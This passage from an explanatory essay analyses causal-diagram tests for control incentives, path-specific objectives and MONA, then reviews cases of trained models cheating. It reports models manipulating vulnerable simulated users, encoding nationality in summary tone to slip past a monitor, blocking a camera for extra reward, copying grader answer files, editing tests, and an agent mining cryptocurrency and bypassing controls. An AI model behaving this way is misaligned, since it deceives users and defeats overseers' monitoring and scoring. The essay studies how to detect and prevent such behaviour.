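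If the diagram separates the reasoning from the final answer and treats the reasoning as the decision, the final answer also meets the criterion, though it is still part of the model's own text. If the verifier runs the response as a program that can overwrite the test file, the diagram needs an arrow from the response to the file, and the file then meets the criterion too.

The repair task has several decisions, so the test doesn't apply to it directly. We can apply it to the first turn by treating the later turns as chance nodes that follow a fixed policy. Two paths then lead from the first action to the reward:

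first action → what the agent reads → later actions → service → reward

first action → write access → service → reward

In the diagram, the fault has arrows to what the agent reads and to the condition of the service. Whether the fix needs write access also has an arrow to the condition of the service. What the agent reads, its write access, its later actions, the condition of the service and the reward all pass the test. The fault and whether the fix needs write access do not pass, because no action changes them.

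So gathering information and acquiring a resource both pass, but the path for information runs through the agent's own later choice. If the fixed policy always applied fix A, there would be no arrow from what the agent reads to what it does next, so reading the log would no longer pass, though gaining write access still would.

Now suppose the booking assistant talks to a traveller, who rates the conversation before setting off. We can treat the assistant's side of the conversation as one decision:

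dialogue → traveller's opinion → rating

Training gives the agent reason to control the traveller's later opinion, because the dialogue affects that opinion and the traveller bases the rating on it. The traveller's earlier opinion also has an arrow to the later one, but the agent has no reason to control it because the dialogue can't change the past.

The ticket passes only if it affects the rating, which it does when the traveller checks it before giving the rating. The path then runs from the dialogue through the ticket and the traveller's opinion to the rating. If the traveller doesn't check, the ticket has no path to the rating, so the assistant has an incentive to convince the traveller that everything is arranged but no incentive to arrange it.

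The graph doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest explanation. Correcting a traveller's mistake about the timetable and giving them a false assurance both affect the rating through the traveller's opinion.

### Models that learned to influence users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to exploit this kind of reward. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. Another language model rated the responses from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users.

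Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Training to maximise average reward can favour this targeting. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 2. Manipulating everyone would change the average rating by 0.08 − 1.96 = −1.88, while manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.08.

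In the diagram, a user's vulnerability has a response incentive, because signs of it in the conversation change which reply earns the best rating. Vulnerability has no control incentive if the model can't affect it, but the user's opinion does have one.

The researchers also tried having another language model veto harmful conversations during training. This didn't always work, and it sometimes encouraged manipulation that was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity could also miss the manipulation.

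The users were simulated and some were exploitable by design, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. High ratings also don't show that a model changed users' opinions as a means of earning them, because a reply can also earn a high rating by agreeing with an opinion the user already held.

### What a path can and cannot establish

A path from the decision through a variable to utility shows that an incentive to control that variable is possible. If there is no such path, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its numerical values. The test is therefore better at ruling incentives out than at predicting what an agent will do. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

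Analysts have to simplify agentic training before they can apply the theorem, because it covers only one decision. They can treat the choice of a whole policy as that decision. Anything that affects the reward and that the agent can affect at any turn then meets the theorem's condition, but the result doesn't show at which turn the incentive arises. Or they can hold the later policy fixed, as in the repair example, but then the result may change as the agent learns.

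A theorem for several decisions would avoid both problems. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves the first complete graphical test for several decisions, but only for value of information. It covers diagrams in which we can optimise the decisions one at a time, starting from the last. The paper leaves instrumental control incentives to future work, and an equivalent result for them still seems to be missing. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends causal diagrams to several agents, which would suit modelling a user who adapts strategically to the assistant.

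The test also depends on drawing the right arrows in the diagram. Suppose a cheerful message always improves the user's mood and always earns a high rating. The good mood might cause the rating, or the message might cause both separately. Records of messages, moods and ratings would look the same in either case, but the user's mood passes the test only if it affects the rating. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example of two diagrams that fit the same data under every policy but imply different incentives. In software, the design often determines which arrows exist, though one overlooked permission can add another.

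A control incentive is different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by why an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. The paper shows that the two share graphical criteria, so the graph alone can't distinguish them.

### Path-specific objectives

A developer can remove a control incentive by changing the objective so that no path leads through the variable to the reward. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks in the reward with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the reward. The prediction must be based on the user's original opinions, because the incentive returns if it takes into account how earlier posts changed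 them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method lets the agent pursue reward through the rest of the world but not through the delicate part, Z:

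1. Choose a default action or policy, such as a neutral reply.
2. Estimate how Z would develop under that default.
3. Evaluate each possible action by the return it would bring if Z developed as in step 2, whatever the action would really do to Z.

The agent chooses the action a that maximises E[ U(a, Z_default) ] instead of E[ U(a, Z_a) ]. The calculation holds the policy for later turns fixed, so the test for a single decision applies. No path leads from the action through Z to the new objective, so the agent has no control incentive on Z. For example, the booking assistant would get the rating the traveller would give its reply if they held the opinion that a neutral reply would have left them with.

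The first test of this was a toy example in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long route and earns 1. If the reward also included a penalty of 11 for pushing someone, the ordinary agent's total would be −1 and the other agent's would still be 1.

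The method removes the agent's reason to cause a change in Z, but not its reason to exploit one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short route. When the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short route. Its average return was 1.43.

They also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's side effects are also harmless, a condition the researchers call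 *stability* and consider hard to prove.

Estimating the objective is also difficult. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish how the same episode would have gone if Z had developed differently, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. For a language model, estimating it would mean predicting how a real person's opinion would have developed after a different reply.

### Immediate reward and an overseer's approval

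MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on programming problems, removes incentives according to when their effects arrive. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards do not count towards the objective.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the path test to this objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a path to utility through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore still has reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, but no reason to set up a trick that would increase later rewards.

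In the repair task with a known fault and q = 0.3, fixing the service at once earns 0.7 on average. If the overseer correctly expects that the fix is certain to work with access, it gives a request for access an approval of 1. The request scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the agent learns to make it. If the overseer thinks access makes no difference and gives 0.7, the request scores 0.6 and the agent learns to fix the service at once. The agent therefore acquires access only when the overseer sees a use for it, so it may go without access that would help.

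MONA doesn't always reduce performance. If the approval equals the expected later reward under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval instead equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as imitating the expert.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to process loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first wrote a summary, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for that decision and −1 for the other, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

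With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's reward fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. MONA therefore lowered the measured reward, but only by the part that came from using nationality.

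The model still hid nationality in the tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The penalty therefore did not cause the hiding. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, covers longer episodes. An agent in a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view and push in two boxes for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data.

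| Training | Blocked the camera for extra reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced this with approval from trained classifiers, and in the best run the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

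Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop when trained with MONA. MONA must therefore do more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the approval was based on the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because this influenced the copy's decision and therefore the approval. In the diagram, this version adds an arrow from a later outcome to the approval, which restores the path that MONA was meant to remove. Using a prediction market to forecast the reward could have the same effect, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward.

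MONA's main drawback is that agents trained with it can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move little approval. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

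Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear. An agent could take the first step of a trick because that step happens to earn approval, or it could follow a habit from earlier training. Like other cheating within a single step, flattery can also survive if a user rates each message as it arrives.

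## What have agents trained with tools actually done?

An agent that copies a password may need it for a later step, or it may be repeating something it has often read or done before. Its behaviour is good evidence that training produced an instrumental subgoal if it meets three conditions:

- the behaviour raises expected reward through a later step;
- it becomes more common during training;
- it fades when the later payoff is gone.

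Developers can test the third condition in two ways. They can train one copy of the repair agent on tasks where write access sometimes helps, and another on tasks where it never does. If only the first copy learns to request access, it learned to do so because access helped. Alternatively, they can make access useless after training and see whether the requests stop. This tests whether the agent has learned when access is useful. An agent that learned to request access because it helped can still fail this second test, because the requests may have become a habit.

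Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment with MONA meets all three conditions, because the model learned to write overly simple tests only when the tests were also credited with the later program's reward. But the researchers had designed the task to allow this. Written answers about fictional scenarios, like those in InstrumentalEval, can't meet the first condition because no later step follows. The cases below are closer to real use, but the evidence for what caused them is weaker.

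### ROME's unplanned use of resources

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with Alibaba. During training, the agent used some of the project's hardware to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attack, but the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

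There is no evidence that the first condition holds, although computing power, money and outside access could help with many goals, and *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects". The paper also says that no prompt asked for these actions and that the tasks didn't require them. It does not compare the rewards of episodes with and without them. A coding agent has no obvious use for cryptocurrency, and the mining took computing power away from training.

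There is also no evidence that the behaviour grew over training or depended on a payoff. The team reported "no clear temporal pattern" in the violations, but it was describing when security alerts occurred, not measuring a trend over training. It later built safety examples for further training, but these were meant to correct the behaviour, not to test whether it depended on a payoff.

It isn't clear whether ROME or another model was responsible. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data. To produce that data, the team had other language models generate example episodes for ROME to learn from.

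According to a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba, a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes actions outside the intended sandbox. But if the statement is right, the mining was a misguided attempt at the task rather than an attempt to acquire a resource.

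The published evidence shows only that an agent used resources in ways its developers had not intended, although a headline like Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* suggests that the agent had a plan of its own.

### Shortcuts in multi-step tasks

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models did this with access to a command line, a Python interpreter and files. The tasks cover data processing, log analysis, speeding up code and reconstructing records. Each kind of task has six steps, which the agent can do separately or in a chain where later steps need earlier results.

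A program searches the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as editing the scoring code or faking an intermediate result. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It noticed the grader's file of answers and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. The run counted both as a correct answer and as an exploit.

The table shows how often five of the models used an exploit, as a percentage of their runs. The harder tasks offer the same shortcuts but take more work to solve without them.

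| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses, but applied reinforcement learning directly to R1-Zero. R1-Zero used more exploits than V3 in all four kinds of task, with an overall difference of 8.9 to 17.4 percentage points (95% interval).

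Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. V3's examples may have taught it to follow the intended procedure, and R1-Zero had no such examples. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning also used single responses to problems with checkable answers, not multi-turn tasks with tools, so it can't have directly rewarded faking a file in a data pipeline. If reinforcement learning did cause the difference, a tendency from single-response training must have carried over to work with tools.

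The smallest percentages also need caution. By the paper's description, each model had at most about 275 scored runs, so V3's 0.6% is fewer than two runs. But the paper also reports a rate above zero for V3 in all four kinds of task, which would take at least four runs with exploits. This inconsistency is too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero, whose 13.9% is about 38 runs.

All 13 models used more exploits on the harder tasks, where a successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easier ones. We would expect this if models take shortcuts when the honest route takes more work, but a model that is stuck for longer also tries more things and has more chances to come across a shortcut.

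The results for chains are similarly ambiguous. Exploits became much more common once a chain had five steps. The fifth step is the first with a check that the agent can't run itself, such as a test on hidden data. The most common exploit in chains was to fake an intermediate result to move on to later steps. This looks like an instrumental subgoal, but the grader recomputes intermediate results and rejects fakes. Faking therefore earned no credit on the benchmark, although the models' training may have rewarded something similar.

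Thaman also made the environments more secure, for example by hiding the grader's files and protecting the scoring code. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is useful for developers, but it doesn't test the third condition, because the models were already trained and the changes mostly took away opportunities to cheat. Hiding the answer file, for example, stops a model from copying it regardless of what the model has learned.

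In 72% of the exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, the model explicitly justified the exploit, often by saying that the shortcut would save time. So these models can describe an exploit as a means to finishing the task, but the written reasoning may not be what caused the exploit.

### Training on tasks that reward cheating

A benchmark run on finished models can't show whether a behaviour grew because it paid. For that, researchers have to do the training themselves. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, did so with four "vulnerability games". Each contained a loophole that the instructions did not mention:

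- the model could earn reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests;
- it could copy text to score better on an automatic measure of quality;
- it could alter an exposed field that held its score;
- it could overstate how sure it was that its answers were correct.

Models often learned to exploit these loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other settings in limited ways, and other models picked them up by imitating the output of a model that had learned them.

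This is good evidence for the second condition, that rewarded exploits grow with training. Williams and colleagues' models, which learned to manipulate simulated users for better ratings, are a similar case. The first condition is more doubtful, because most of these loopholes don't need a later step. Copied text, for example, is scored directly. Altering the score field is closer to a subgoal, since the change matters only when something reads the field afterwards.

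In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning than by imitation. So an exploit that survives further training may still have started because it was rewarded.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on longer tasks with tools, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. In some environments, the model could see and edit the test cases. In others, the model was told to rebuild part of a software library while the original, which it was forbidden to use, was still installed. The model could make up to 32 tool calls per episode, and a training run had 16,000 episodes.

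The researchers then tested the model on new coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no correct solution could pass. The prompt told the model to stop and report such tests. gpt-oss-20b cheated to pass them 3% of the time before training and 38% afterwards. On a second set of impossible tasks, based on real software repositories, cheating rose only slightly.

The researchers also tested whether *character training*, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles, would prevent this. One of the principles was never to game an evaluation. The character-trained models still learned to cheat on the coding problems. Rewarding them during the same training for good answers to questions about their principles did not reduce the cheating. On written tasks unlike the coding environments, however, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same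 training.

The second condition clearly holds here, and the training was designed to reward cheating. But the tests count two different behaviors as cheating. Editing a test file is an instrumental subgoal, whereas writing a program that returns the expected wrong answer satisfies a bad test directly. The overall rate of 38% doesn't show how much the model learned to do each.

As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained two of the character-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. They restored the test files before scoring, so editing the tests could not raise the score. The control helps show whether side effects come from rewarded cheating. One model lied more about factual questions after training on the hackable tasks, but it also did so after ordinary bug-fixing, so rewarded cheating may not be the cause. The control is less suited to testing our third condition, because it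 changed the tasks as well as whether cheating was rewarded. It also had only one run per model and did not include gpt-oss-20b without character training.

The same paper has a cleaner comparison for a different behaviour. The researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to about 60% of new requests of this kind. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests in training with harmless ones and changed nothing else, the rate rose only to about 8%, which was gpt-oss-20b's rate before any of this training. The reward for harmful answers therefore caused most of the increase. However, answering was not a subgoal, because it earned the reward directly.

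In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls during internal security tests and broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), related cheating had increased and been reinforced during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible. The break-in happened in testing, so it shows little about what training had rewarded, and an increase during one run doesn't establish whether reward or something else caused it.

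### Four explanations

Some of this behaviour may be imitation. Language models learn from text about programmers who disable failing tests and people who mine cryptocurrency, and a model may copy them in a similar situation, whether or not it helps. If imitation is the whole explanation, the behaviour should already occur before reinforcement learning and should not become more common when it is rewarded. Imitation could explain ROME's mining, but not the rise from 3% to 38% in gpt-oss-20b.

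Chance is another possible explanation, since random sampling during training sometimes produces unlikely actions. ROME's training used more than a million recorded episodes, and an action with a probability of one in 100,000 per episode would occur about ten times in a million episodes. If chance were the only cause, such actions would stay rare, but the ROME paper gives no rates that could rule out chance.

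Faulty rewards probably best explain much of the cheating on coding tasks. They are common when developers generate tasks automatically. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of command-line tasks for training agents and used a language model to check them. The model rated the verifiers in 76.4% of the tasks as too weak to enforce a correct solution, and flagged 10.9% of the tasks for giving away the answer in their starting files. The researchers then repaired or dropped the faulty tasks. Training on such tasks without repairing them could teach an agent to look for answer files, because this often works.

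The last explanation is instrumental learning, in which training reinforces an action because of what it makes possible later. This overlaps with the previous explanation, since editing a test is a means of exploiting a faulty verifier. The distinction matters for prevention because a better verifier removes the reason to edit tests but not the reason to acquire write access that actually helps with the task.

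### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training copies of one model on three versions of the repair task, with the same prompts, tools and penalty for requesting write access. In the first version, access has no effect. In the second, some fixes fail without it, and the verifier is sound. In the third, access doesn't help with the repair but lets the agent edit the test that decides the reward. For each version, the table shows which explanations predict that requests for access will become more common.

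| Explanation | Access has no effect | Access helps the repair | Access exposes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | no | no | no |
| Chance | no | no | no |
| Exploiting a faulty reward only | no | no | yes |
| Instrumental learning | no | yes | yes |

The middle version matters most, because only instrumental learning predicts an increase there. The version in which access has no effect tests whether training makes the model request more things in general.

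The table lists the same predictions for imitation and chance, but researchers could tell them apart before training starts. If the model is imitating people, requests should be more common when the prompt resembles text in which people ask for access. If the requests are due to chance, they should be about equally rare with any prompt.

Researchers would need a starting model that already requests access occasionally. They would also need several runs of each version, because a single run can miss a useful action by chance. As a further check, they could keep the version in which access helps but give each turn credit only for its own reward, as in MONA. Since the environment would be the same, any difference in requests would come from whether credit for the repair reached the earlier turn.

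If requests did increase where access helps, the researchers could give the trained agent new tasks whose prompts state that every fix works without access. If the agent still requests access, it has learned a habit rather than something about when access is useful, though the same incentive can produce either.
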